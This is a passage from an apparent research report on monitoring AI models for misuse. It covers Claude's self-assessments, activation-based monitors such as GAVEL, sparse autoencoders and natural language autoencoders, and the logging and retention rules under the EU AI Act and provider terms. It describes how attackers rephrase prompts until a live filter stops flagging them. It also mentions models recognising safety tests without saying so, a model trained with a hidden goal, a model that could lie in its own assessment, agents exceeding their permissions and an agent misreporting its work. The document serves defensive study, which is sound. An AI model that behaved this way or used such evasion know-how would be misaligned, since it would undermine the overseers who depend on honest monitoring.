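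A nightly search is too slow to stop an intrusion that takes only a few hours. It is also better at catching people who misuse Claude repeatedly than someone who makes one dangerous request. The classifiers that run during the reply are more likely to stop that person. If an operation spreads its work across accounts that seem to belong to different organisations, grouping by organisation won't connect them, so Anthropic still needs tools like Clio.

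An administrator can also add exceptions to the instruction, such as a note that a user has permission to look for flaws in a particular open-source system. Claude then accepts work on that system but still flags attacks on anything else. This reduces false alarms about honest security testers, whose requests look like an attacker's. However, someone has to verify the permission first, and the exception would also cover anyone who stole the tester's API key.

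### Why an assessment costs so little

When a language model processes a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. The key helps determine how much weight the token gets when the model processes later tokens, and the value is what the token contributes to those calculations. The model stores both in a KV cache so it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token.

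By the end of a reply, the cache already contains the conversation. Only the instruction and the assessment itself need new keys and values, so the extra cost is roughly

extra cost = (a + b) / t

Here a is the number of tokens in the instruction, b is the number in the assessment, and t is the number of new tokens the model processed in that turn. Suppose the instruction has 40 tokens and the assessment has ten. Together they add 1% to an agent's turn of 5,000 tokens, and 25% to a short question and answer of 200 tokens. The average in Anthropic's traffic was under 2%, according to 凤凰网, presumably because long turns account for most of the computation. The site also reports that an assessment is about ten tokens long. That is too short to include a sentence of explanation, so the figure may cover only the coded fields.

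A separate classifier has to read the conversation, often along with a long set of rules. If it rereads everything after each of 20 turns of 5,000 tokens, it processes about 1.05 million tokens, compared with 1,000 for the 20 self-assessments in this example. With its own cache, the classifier could read each token only once, but it would still process 100,000 tokens, and the second cache would take up memory. A smaller classifier narrows the gap by doing less computation per token, but it is also less accurate.

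Self-assessment uses the full model to check every conversation for every kind of harm. Anthropic's weapons classifiers take about as little compute when a probe screens the traffic first, but they check for only a few kinds of weapons.

*Prefix Probing* (2025) describes another detector that relies on the cache. It adds each of several short phrases to a separate copy of the stored conversation. The extra computation is about the number of phrases multiplied by their average length.

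### How Claude learned to make assessments

The instruction can be short because Claude learned the rules in training. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments of conversations. Anthropic then trained Claude to produce the same assessments, using a loss that counts only the assessment's tokens:

loss = −Σₜ ln p(xₜ | all earlier tokens), summed over the tokens of the assessment

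Here p is the probability that Claude gives to the correct next token xₜ. Claude reads the user's messages and its own replies before the assessment, but they add nothing to the loss. Some of these messages are harmful, and training Claude to predict a request for malware, or a reply that provided it, might have made Claude more likely to write such things itself.

In a second stage, Anthropic used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. 凤凰网 lists six criteria: whether the assessment had a valid format, whether it correctly identified a violation, whether the category and subcategory were right, whether it correctly recorded a refusal, and how close its priority score was to the teacher's.

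This method also passes on the teacher model's mistakes. If Mythos Preview doesn't recognise a type of fraud as harmful, its examples train Claude to allow that fraud.

### Agreement with a stronger classifier

Anthropic tested self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 by comparing its results with those of a stronger model instructed to classify the same conversations. At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger model classified as potentially harmful and 94% of those it classified as high-priority. The second figure matters more because reviewers have time for only a small share of the flags.

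Nobody knows how much misuse the reference classifier missed, so neither figure measures the share of all misuse that self-assessment catches. If the classifier's flags are all correct but cover only half of the misuse, self-assessment catches between 39% of all misuse (if it finds none of the other half) and 89% (if it finds all of it). If they cover 90% of the misuse, the range narrows to about 70% to 80%.

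The reference classifier can also be wrong. Some of the 22% that self-assessment did not flag may have been harmless, and some of self-assessment's apparent false alarms may have been real misuse. Training had also pushed Claude towards a stronger model's judgements. If the reference classifier misses the same kinds of misuse as that model, its agreement with Claude will overstate how well the monitoring works.

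To test whether Claude could recognise kinds of harm missing from these lessons, Anthropic removed all the examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Claude still caught nearly as many cases in the missing category, and for fraud it caught at least 80 to 90%. 凤凰网 concludes that Claude understands malicious intent and isn't just memorising forbidden words. That is plausible, but Claude had certainly read about hacking and fraud in its general training, so the result is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't need examples of every familiar crime and weaker evidence that Claude would recognise a new one.

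*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found a similar advantage for general models in an earlier comparison. Asking a general-purpose model whether a question was harmful worked much better than using the specialised products on the market. Some of those products detected almost none of the harmful questions that users asked directly.

### Results for larger and smaller models

Zhang and colleagues report that more capable models are better at self-assessment. 凤凰网 gives figures for four models of different sizes. At a 1% false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of the violations and the largest 96%. Random flagging would have caught 1%, so even the smallest did better than chance, but it would be a poor monitor. The 96% is well above Fable 5's 78%, but the two figures probably come from different tests.

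The models that could help an attacker most are also the best at recognising the attack, which is convenient for a provider. An ordinary classifier doesn't improve when the provider releases a stronger model, so someone has to improve it separately.

Self-assessment would miss most of the abuse on smaller models. Writing scam messages or fake comments doesn't require the most capable model, and someone who sends millions of them has a reason to choose a smaller, cheaper one. The provider could have a larger model read some of those conversations, but it would have to process them from the beginning because it can't use the smaller model's cache.

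### Misuse that other monitors missed

Since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found. In the most serious case, it flagged more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from one API customer. Anthropic sent the evidence to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that receives such reports from technology companies.

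The number shows how much the other monitors could miss even when the traffic came from one customer, but it doesn't show that self-assessment caught the abuse early. If the violations took place after June, Claude had assessed a great many of these conversations before anyone stopped the abuse. If some were older, the new method may have found in a day violations that the other monitors had missed for months. An API customer can also be a business whose own users write the prompts, so the flags identify the account but not who was responsible.

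In September, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to write scripts for a large romance and investment scam. Other monitors overlooked the scripts, perhaps because code that sends messages and tracks replies is not unusual. A model that has just written the code has the rest of the conversation in its cache, including anything the user said about what the scripts were for.

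凤凰网 mentions other findings, including attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning in order to copy the model, attempts at prompt injection, and cases in which an agent did more than its user had permitted. The last group shows that the assessments can also help with problems that no malicious user caused.

Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has also helped to improve Anthropic's other classifiers. A natural way to do this is to look for conversations that self-assessment flags and a classifier doesn't. People can then check these conversations and use the harmful ones to train the classifier, which can act during a reply. Anthropic had used disagreements between Clio and its classifiers in much the same way, but Clio compared whole clusters, while self-assessment flags individual conversations and gives a reason for each.

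### The objection to self-judgement

If a jailbreak has led the model to treat a harmful request as acceptable, the model may make the same mistake when it judges the conversation. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a "circular dependency". O'Shei argues that small moderation models understand less but are at least isolated from the prompt or persona that led the main model to cooperate.

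A separate classifier that reads the whole conversation is only partly isolated from a jailbreak, because it reads the jailbreak too, and some jailbreaks work against both Claude and the classifier. But it hasn't been playing a role that the user assigned, as Claude may have, and it may have different weaknesses.

There is some evidence that a model can help with a request and still recognise that it is harmful. In tests reported in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the questions it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Those models are old, and they were judging the user's question, which is easier than judging a conversation in which they have already been persuaded to help.

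The 78% agreement on Fable 5 combines conversations in which Claude refused with those in which it helped, so it doesn't settle the objection. Suppose that Claude refused in 700 of 1,000 harmful conversations and later flagged 95% of those, or 665. It would then reach 78% overall by flagging only 115 of the 300 conversations in which it helped, or 38%. In this invented example, the overall result is good even though the result is poor for the cases that matter most. Separate figures for the two groups would test the objection much better.

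When Anthropic tested Claude's self-assessments as a live filter to block attacks, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, so about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked still did. 凤凰网 explains that a live block shows attackers which wording triggered it, so they can keep changing the request until Claude complies and its assessment doesn't flag the conversation.

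Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, where a user gets no immediate sign of a flag. An attacker who has persuaded Claude to help has no feedback to use in manipulating the assessment too. This is a reasonable approach, but Claude has already given the help by the time anyone acts. The secrecy is also incomplete, because a banned user can infer that something in the account's traffic led to the ban, and Anthropic has now published the method.

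Zhang and colleagues present self-assessment as an additional layer of defence. The misuse it has found shows that it can detect misuse the separate monitors miss, and those monitors may catch some of the conversations in which a jailbreak has misled the model in its assessment as well as its reply. O'Shei likewise expects providers to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that a model's own reasoning can't override, and points out that business customers who rely on Anthropic's assessments alone have no independent check. A model that had learned to deceive people would be a harder case, since it could lie in the assessment as easily as in the reply.

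## Tools that show why a conversation was flagged

An activation probe gives a conversation a score but no reason. A reviewer who sees 0.93 can't tell whether the score came from a phishing email, a lesson about phishing or something irrelevant such as formatting. An auditor needs to know what the monitor responds to in general, and a banned user who appeals needs a specific accusation to answer. Claude adds a sentence of explanation to its self-assessments, but that sentence may not describe what led to the flag. Several research groups have instead looked for the reason in the activations.

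### GAVEL's rules

GAVEL, a monitor developed at universities in Israel and India, detects small concepts in a model's activations and combines them in logical rules. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (*GAVEL*, 2026) took the idea from computer security, where teams share rules, such as the YARA rules that Anthropic uses, for recognising attacks. They defined 23 concepts, which they call "cognitive elements". Some are things the model does, such as creating content or making a threat. Others are instructions to a person, such as to click a link, or topics, such as taxes.

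GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 short examples of each element. The researchers had the monitored model revise each example while "thinking about" the element, and recorded its activations as it wrote. This gave clearer patterns than having the model only read the examples. They then trained a small recurrent network to give each element its own probability, so it can detect several at once.

The rule for phishing is

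flag if create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information)

"Provide" means telling someone to hand over information. Suppose a user asks the model to write a message from a bank telling customers to follow a link and confirm their card number. The model is creating content, and the message contains the other three elements, so GAVEL flags it. If the user only asks how phishing works, the answer may mention personal information, but the model isn't drafting a message for anyone, so the rule shouldn't apply. When GAVEL flags a conversation, the reviewer can see which elements it detected and at which words.

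The rule's faults are visible too. It would flag an honest newsletter that asks readers to click a link, because that also combines "create content" with "click". A provider could change the rule to require both a link and personal information, without retraining anything, but the rule would then miss phishing that relies on the link alone. Clerical errors are also easy to find. The paper's plain-language version of this rule has "grant" where the formula has the number for "provide".

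In most of the tests, an element counted if it appeared anywhere in the conversation, so two unrelated parts of a long conversation could together satisfy a rule. But GAVEL can use a shorter window.

A provider that wants a score instead of a yes or no can combine the probabilities of the k elements that a rule requires:

rule score = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ)^(1/k)

If two required elements each have a probability of 0.9, the rule score is 0.9. If their probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the average is 0.5, but the rule score is only about 0.22 because one required element is probably missing.

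### Tests on artificial conversations

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. GPT-4.1 wrote 150 harmful conversations of each kind and 500 harmless conversations on similar subjects. The researchers used 50 of the harmful conversations of each kind to set thresholds. The table gives averages over the nine kinds, with Mistral-7B as the monitored model. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless conversations that the monitor does not flag.

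| Monitor | AUC | Balanced accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 96% | under 1% |
| Classifier trained on activations from whole misuse categories | 0.97 | 92% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4, Meta's text classifier | 0.87 | 93% | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.69 | 69% | under 1% |

The classifier in the second row is the closest to an ordinary probe. It wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing, while GAVEL flagged almost none. But the researchers trained that classifier on 9,000 malicious conversations and apparently no harmless ones. GAVEL may have much less of an advantage over a probe that also learned from harmless examples, as Google's did.

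GPT-4.1 also wrote both the examples used to train GAVEL and the conversations used to test it. The two sets may share a style that real users don't write in, and Fomin's experiments showed how much a probe's accuracy can fall on data from a new source.

The false-positive rates are also inconsistent. The main results show no false alarms for online-shopping scams or racist content, but another comparison in the same paper gives rates of 14% and 9% for what appears to be the same version of GAVEL. GAVEL flagged 0.8% of ordinary conversations in one public dataset and 8.8% in another.

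GPT-4, used as a text monitor, matched GAVEL on undisguised conversations. When the researchers surrounded harmful content with harmless chatter, GPT-4 caught only 12% of the conversations that encouraged delusions and 15% of those with election propaganda, while GAVEL caught more than 85% in every category. GPT-4 is an old model, though, and a newer one might be less affected by the chatter. GAVEL also had 86% to 98% recall in Spanish and Mandarin on the four kinds of misuse tested, although its training examples were in English. It added about 0.2 milliseconds per token to the roughly 32 that Mistral needed.

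Nobody has yet tested GAVEL against an attacker who tries to get harmful help without triggering its elements. Rozenfeld and colleagues expect such evasion to be difficult, because a scam that depends on threats is less effective without them. However, they want providers to share their rules, and attackers could read any public ones. They presented GAVEL at the Black Hat security conference in summer 2026, when SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) described it as "still a research project".

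### Sparse autoencoders

GAVEL can only detect concepts that someone chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns its own set of features by splitting activations into parts and putting them back together:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations for one token. Each d is a feature, a fixed list of numbers as long as x, and each z is the strength of that feature at this token. The network may have hundreds of thousands of features, but training allows only a few to be active at once. Suppose the feature "payment" is (1, 0, 1) and the feature "threat" is (0, 1, 1). The activations (2, 3, 5) are then 2 × payment + 3 × threat, which is easier to interpret. After training, a person or another model names each feature by reading the passages where it is strongest and guessing what they have in common.

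A monitor can use the strengths of these features instead of the raw activations. If "threat" has a strength of 3 and a learned weight of 1.2, and "payment" has a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.8, they add 3.6 and 1.6 to the score. Adding b = −3 gives a total of 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 90%. A reviewer can see how much each feature contributed, but the explanation can mislead if the features' names are inaccurate.

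Anthropic tried this early on for conversations about biological weapons. In October 2024, its researchers reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's interpretability research site, that features had an advantage over raw activations in a few situations, but that raw activations were a strong and much simpler alternative.

OpenAI made a broader comparison in April 2025. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, used a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with about 512,000 features, 64 of them active per token in training. They compared four methods:

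- asking the model directly whether a passage contained, say, harassment
- a plain probe on the passage's last token
- a "prompted" probe like David and Fomin's, which read the activations after that question
- an SAE probe, which took each feature's highest strength anywhere in the passage and used the 1,000 features that best separated the two classes

The tasks were detecting harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. With few labelled examples, the prompted probe was generally the best probe, and asking the model was a strong alternative that needed no examples. With many examples, all three probes could do better than asking, and the SAE probe was about as good as the prompted one and better than the plain one. The SAE probe needs no extra pass through the model for each passage, so Tillman and Mossing recommend it when a provider can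 train an SAE but can't run another prompt on every passage.

The SAE probe lost its advantage when the researchers trained the probes on English and tested them on other languages. It generalised worse than the plain probe, while the prompted probe did as well as the plain probe or better. Combining prompts with SAEs added little. The researchers also mention that a much smaller model, trained specifically for moderation, matched or slightly beat the best of these methods on harassment and violence. They put little effort into wording their questions and didn't let the model reason before answering, so simply asking a current model would probably work better than it did here.

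With the largest training set, ten features were enough for competitive detection of harassment. This is the most encouraging result for readability, because a reviewer could read a list of ten. But Tillman and Mossing measured accuracy and did not test whether such a list would help anyone understand why a conversation was flagged.

### Translating activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe an activation in ordinary sentences, so nobody has to name features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for several Claude models at Anthropic. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives the activations h for one token and writes a description. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training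 reduces the difference between the two:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here ĥ is the reconstruction. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor can't recover it, so training pushes the verbaliser to include it. The finished NLAs' loss was 60% to 80% lower than the error from always guessing the average activation.

This formula doesn't require the description to make sense to a person. In some early experiments, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. Anthropic therefore first trained both copies on readable summaries written by Claude, and the text then stayed mostly readable.

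Anthropic used NLAs to help audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLAs' descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the reply began, as if the user were a Russian speaker, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. NLAs also showed signs that Claude recognised some safety tests as tests without saying so.

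In another experiment, AI agents had to find the hidden goal of a model that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. Agents with an NLA could find the goal without seeing the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help, because they found features for individual habits but not for the idea that connected them. When the agents could search only the early training data, which described that idea openly, a text search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

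### Plausible but false explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the activations contain or what caused the result. NLAs often produce text that reads well but isn't faithful in its details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims were common and that further training didn't make them much rarer.

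Claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several nearby tokens. A reviewer can check claims about the conversation against the transcript. Claims about the model's processing are harder to check, because there is no text to compare them with. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may add a plausible guess that the activations don't support.

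One way to test such a claim is to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. When Claude reached the end of a line about grabbing a carrot, the NLA's description suggested that Claude was preparing to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's own activations. Claude switched to a rhyme such as "mouse" about half the time. This is good evidence that the description had captured something Claude was using, but checking every flag this way would be laborious.

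In a malicious-use investigation, a hurried reviewer might believe an NLA description that wrongly mentioned a victim or a weapon, and the user would have no way to find out where the accusation came from. The descriptions can also include traits such as the user's gender or occupation, which a reviewer may not need to know.

NLAs also take too much compute for routine monitoring. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of an 18,600-token agent session, the median length in Reflection AI's data, would take more than nine million. A provider could instead explain only the 20 tokens with the highest probe scores, which would take about 10,000 tokens. But the NLA would describe the activations at those tokens, not how the probe calculated its scores. If the formatting had caused the high scores, the NLA might still produce a convincing description of fraud.

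### Single neurons as detectors

A model's layers are built from units called neurons. Many researchers had turned to SAEs because a neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons could detect harmful text anyway, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons in open-weight models by looking at the passages that activated each neuron most and at its effects on the model's output. This method requires no labelled examples or extra network.

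The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could therefore help detect a new kind of abuse before a provider has enough examples to train a probe.

A neuron's description can still mislead. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatically written description doesn't mention John, so a reviewer who relied on it would misunderstand a flag based on this neuron. However, in the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

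Goodfire is more optimistic about descriptions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in a Qwen model. A judge using only a neuron's description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. But the test compared passages that activate the neuron with random text, and a phishing email is much easier to distinguish from random text than from a lesson about phishing.

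Tigges and colleagues also found that the model worked almost as well with only the strongest 8% or so of certain neurons active. inneratom-ai (2026) repeated this kind of test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A full explanation of how a model produced a harmful reply would therefore probably get longer as models grow, even if a detector needs only a few neurons.

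### Readable tools beside ordinary probes

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already use activation probes on real traffic. The evidence for the more readable tools comes from research:

| Tool | What a reviewer would see | Main evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | The rule, its elements and the words that triggered them | Artificial conversations, plus 1,000 ordinary ones from public datasets |
| SAE probe | A list of features and their contributions to the score | Labelled passages for moderation and other tasks |
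| NLA | A few short paragraphs about one token | Audits of Claude models |
| Neurons | Neurons with written descriptions | Tests on open-weight models |

The NLA study drew on some real user traffic, including conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as jailbreak attempts. But the researchers used this traffic only to check that signs of Claude recognising a test were rarer outside tests, not to look for malicious users.

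On present evidence, a well-trained probe is the better choice for catching misuse. It takes almost no compute to run, and the readable tools haven't been shown to be more accurate on real traffic. Many flags don't need an elaborate explanation. A probe that scores every token can locate the suspicious passage, and a reviewer can usually see what is wrong with a phishing email by reading it. A banned user needs to know which rule the provider thinks they broke and which messages broke it. A list of features would add little and could help a malicious user avoid the next flag.

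Readable features are more useful for checking the monitor. The probes in *False Sense of Security* flagged questions about killing a Python process, and a list of active features might have shown before deployment that they were reacting to violent words. A provider needs to run this check only occasionally, on a sample of flags, so the extra computation matters much less than it would for every conversation. The provider can use the results to improve the training data for an ordinary probe.

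GAVEL is better suited to everyday monitoring because its rules both produce the flag and explain it. A company could also use them for its own policy without collecting thousands of examples. But GAVEL doesn't explain why it detected a particular element. If it reports a threat where there is none, the reviewer has only a score from another small network, with no reason for it.

These explanations could be readable without improving reviewers' decisions. A provider could test whether they help by giving two groups of reviewers the same flagged conversations, including some false alarms, and showing the explanations to only one group. If the explanations were persuasive but unfaithful, that group might uphold more of the false alarms.

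## Rules on keeping logs and on who may inspect them

A reviewer can check a flag only while the conversation that triggered it is still stored. Providers mostly set the retention period themselves, in their terms of service. The European Union's AI Act also has rules on logging, but they cover few of the systems that malicious users have misused so far.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The Act's logging rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or policing. Others are safety components of products, such as medical devices and lifts, that are covered by the EU product rules listed in Annex I.

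The Act uses "provider" for a company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and "deployer" for an organisation that uses the system. Suppose a software firm uses Claude to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells it to a hospital. The firm is the provider of the high-risk system and the hospital is the deployer. Anthropic only supplies the underlying model.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be designed to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise new risks or substantial changes, follow the system's performance after its sale and monitor its daily operation. The Act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that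 produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* guide recommends logging each result with its metadata, so that engineers can find the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour.

Article 19 requires the software firm to keep any of these logs that it controls. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Act's text online, gives the period as at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for logs the hospital controls. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period. Neither article would make Anthropic keep its own copy of the prompts for six months, so the firm or the hospital would have to save what it needs.

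None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market by then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. But if it is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

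### Chatbots and general-purpose models

A chatbot or coding agent isn't high-risk merely because someone could use it for a crime. Articles 12, 19 and 26 would therefore probably not have covered the accounts in the 2025 espionage campaign and the Cambodian romance scam. The Act also exempts military systems and people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that it also exempts open-source systems, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules.

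Companies that make general-purpose models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, have separate duties. They must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body. The law firm Steptoe points out that the 2026 amendment didn't postpone any of these duties.

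None of these duties sets a period for keeping users' prompts. A more detailed voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, asks makers of the most powerful models to monitor those models after release and gives privacy-preserving logging as one possible method. It also asks them to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and to keep the related records for at least five years. But if a company deletes a conversation before anyone connects it with an incident, those records can't include it.

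The 2026 amendment comes closer to requiring companies to watch for malicious users. Since 2 December 2026, a company may not offer a system that foreseeably produces child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless it has adequate safeguards. The European Union lists abuse detection as a possible safeguard. It says a company that controls access to its system, for instance through a website, could also track and report misuse if it complies with privacy law. This gives providers a legal reason to monitor ordinary chatbots, but only for this kind of harm.

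### How long OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep traffic

The table gives the three companies' current terms for API traffic. "Zero retention" is an arrangement for approved business customers who don't want the provider to keep their prompts and replies.

| Provider | Ordinary traffic | Flagged traffic | "Zero retention" traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or it is reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Prompts and replies left out of the abuse logs, with some exceptions |
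| Anthropic | Up to 30 days | Content for up to 2 years, classifier scores for up to 7 | Available for older models, but the Fable and Mythos models normally require 30 days |
| Google | 55 days | Staff may review it, but no separate period given | Content, network addresses and account IDs removed before logging |

OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review, whatever the customer's settings. It can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for certain models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. It then keeps whatever its classifiers flag, and staff can read it. However, OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which gives a dishonest customer time to leave. Withdrawing zero retention also can't recover earlier conversations.

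Anthropic introduced its 30-day minimum on 9 June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its *Covered Models* page extends the minimum to their successors but temporarily exempts some customers for internal business uses. *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the periods for flagged traffic, which also apply to consumer accounts. Anthropic generally keeps other consumer chats until the user deletes them. It then removes them from its systems within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my data?*, so a malicious user whom no monitor has flagged can erase the evidence fairly quickly.

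The 55-day period comes from Google's *Additional usage policies* for the Gemini API. Zero retention on the API depends on which features a customer uses. When Gemini uses Google Search to support its answers, Google stores the prompts and replies for 30 days, and customers can't turn this storage off. Zero retention may be impossible with some advanced models on Google's cloud platform, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

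### What remains after 45 days

Suppose a company discovers on 15 April that someone used an AI agent to break into its network on 1 March. It tells the provider the same day, 45 days after the intrusion.

If no monitor had flagged the session, OpenAI and Anthropic would normally have deleted it by now. They might still have the account and its payment records, but not what the user asked for or what the agent did. Google would have the full exchange for another ten days. If Anthropic had flagged the session, its investigators could read it for up to two years. For the five years after that, they might have only a classifier score, showing that a monitor had flagged the exchange as suspicious but not what it contained.

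With zero retention, even a quick investigation would find little. OpenAI would still have its administrative logs, which it keeps separately from prompts and replies. They could show when someone created an API key or added a user, but not what that person did with the model. Google's cleaned record wouldn't even identify the account. In either case, the best evidence would be whatever the customer had saved.

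For a longer campaign, the number of days lost is

days lost = max(0, d − r)

A provider loses the earliest logs of a misuse campaign if the first flag comes after the retention period has passed. If the first flag comes 45 days after the misuse began, a provider that keeps logs for 30 days has lost the first 15 days of the campaign, while one that keeps them for 55 days has lost nothing. The early days are often the most informative because they can show how the attacker got access and who the first victims were. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, so it would have had all the attack traffic even under a 30-day limit.

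### What to record about an agent

A chat log needs little more than the user's messages and the model's replies. With an agent, an investigator also has to establish what the software did. A RAND guide, RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains*, recommends recording the agent's activity, its tool calls and the sequence of prompts, and searching them for patterns of misuse. A useful record of one step might look like this:

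| Field | Invented example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time and position | 14:03:07, step 2 of session 5512 | The order of events |
| Identity | Customer 81, end user 17, API key 4 | Whom to investigate and which key to cancel |
| Prompt | "Clean up the old server" | What the user asked for |
| Tool call | Delete the database "billing" | What the agent tried to do |
| Result | Succeeded, 40,000 records deleted | Whether it caused harm |
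| Model version | Model B, updated 3 March | Which safeguards were active |
| Monitor score | 0.91 from monitor 7, threshold 0.80 | Whether the monitor noticed |
| Action taken | Session closed at 14:03:09 | How quickly the provider responded |

The score is of little use without the monitor's version and threshold. The result needs its own field because an agent's account of its work can be wrong, as Claude's sometimes was in the espionage campaign.

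The recorded result of a tool call may be unreliable if the tool runs on the user's computer, since the provider sees only what that computer sends back. Results may also contain stolen files or passwords, and a complete log would then give the provider another copy of the victim's data. For large results, it may be better to keep only the size, the type of data and a hash (a short code calculated from the contents).

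### Detecting changes with chained hashes

An outsider has little reason to trust a log that its owner could secretly rewrite. Hashes can make such changes visible. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a good hash function even a small change gives a completely different one. In a chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

Hᵢ = hash(entryᵢ, Hᵢ₋₁)

Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. A much weaker function is enough to show the principle. Suppose software converts each log entry i into a number nᵢ. The entry's hash, Hᵢ, is the last three digits of 31 · Hᵢ₋₁ + nᵢ, starting from H₀ = 0.

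| Entry | n | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1. User asks the agent to clean up a server | 12 | 31 × 0 + 12 | 012 |
| 2. Agent deletes the billing database | 45 | 31 × 12 + 45 | 417 |
| 3. Monitor closes the session | 30 | 31 × 417 + 30 = 12,957 | 957 |

Suppose someone edits entry 2 so that it records the agent only listing the database, and n changes from 45 to 52. The hash of entry 2 becomes 424 and the hash of entry 3 becomes 174. Neither matches its stored value, so an auditor who recalculates the chain knows that someone has changed the log, starting at entry 2.

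However, a person who controls the whole log could replace the stored hashes with 424 and 174, and the chain would look intact. The provider can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside the company. An auditor who received 957 on the day would know that a log ending in 174 was not the original. The auditor would also notice if someone had removed entry 3, because the log would end in 417.

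A chain can't show what an altered entry originally contained or who changed it. It also can't reveal an entry that was false from the start, or an event that the system never logged. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers and the accompanying logging were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and even a perfect chain would have had no broken links to reveal the gap. An auditor could find such a gap by comparing the number of log entries with an independent count of the requests the model served.

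The provider can delete old prompts without breaking the chain if the chain holds only a hash of each prompt combined with a random number. After 30 days, the provider deletes the prompt and the random number but keeps the hash. If the hash were made from the prompt alone, someone could guess a short prompt and check whether its hash matched.

Logs of this kind can also protect users from the provider's own staff. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a "tamper-proof log" that records each time a reviewer opens a retained conversation. Reviewers can't alter the log, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it uses chained hashes.

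### Security and privacy

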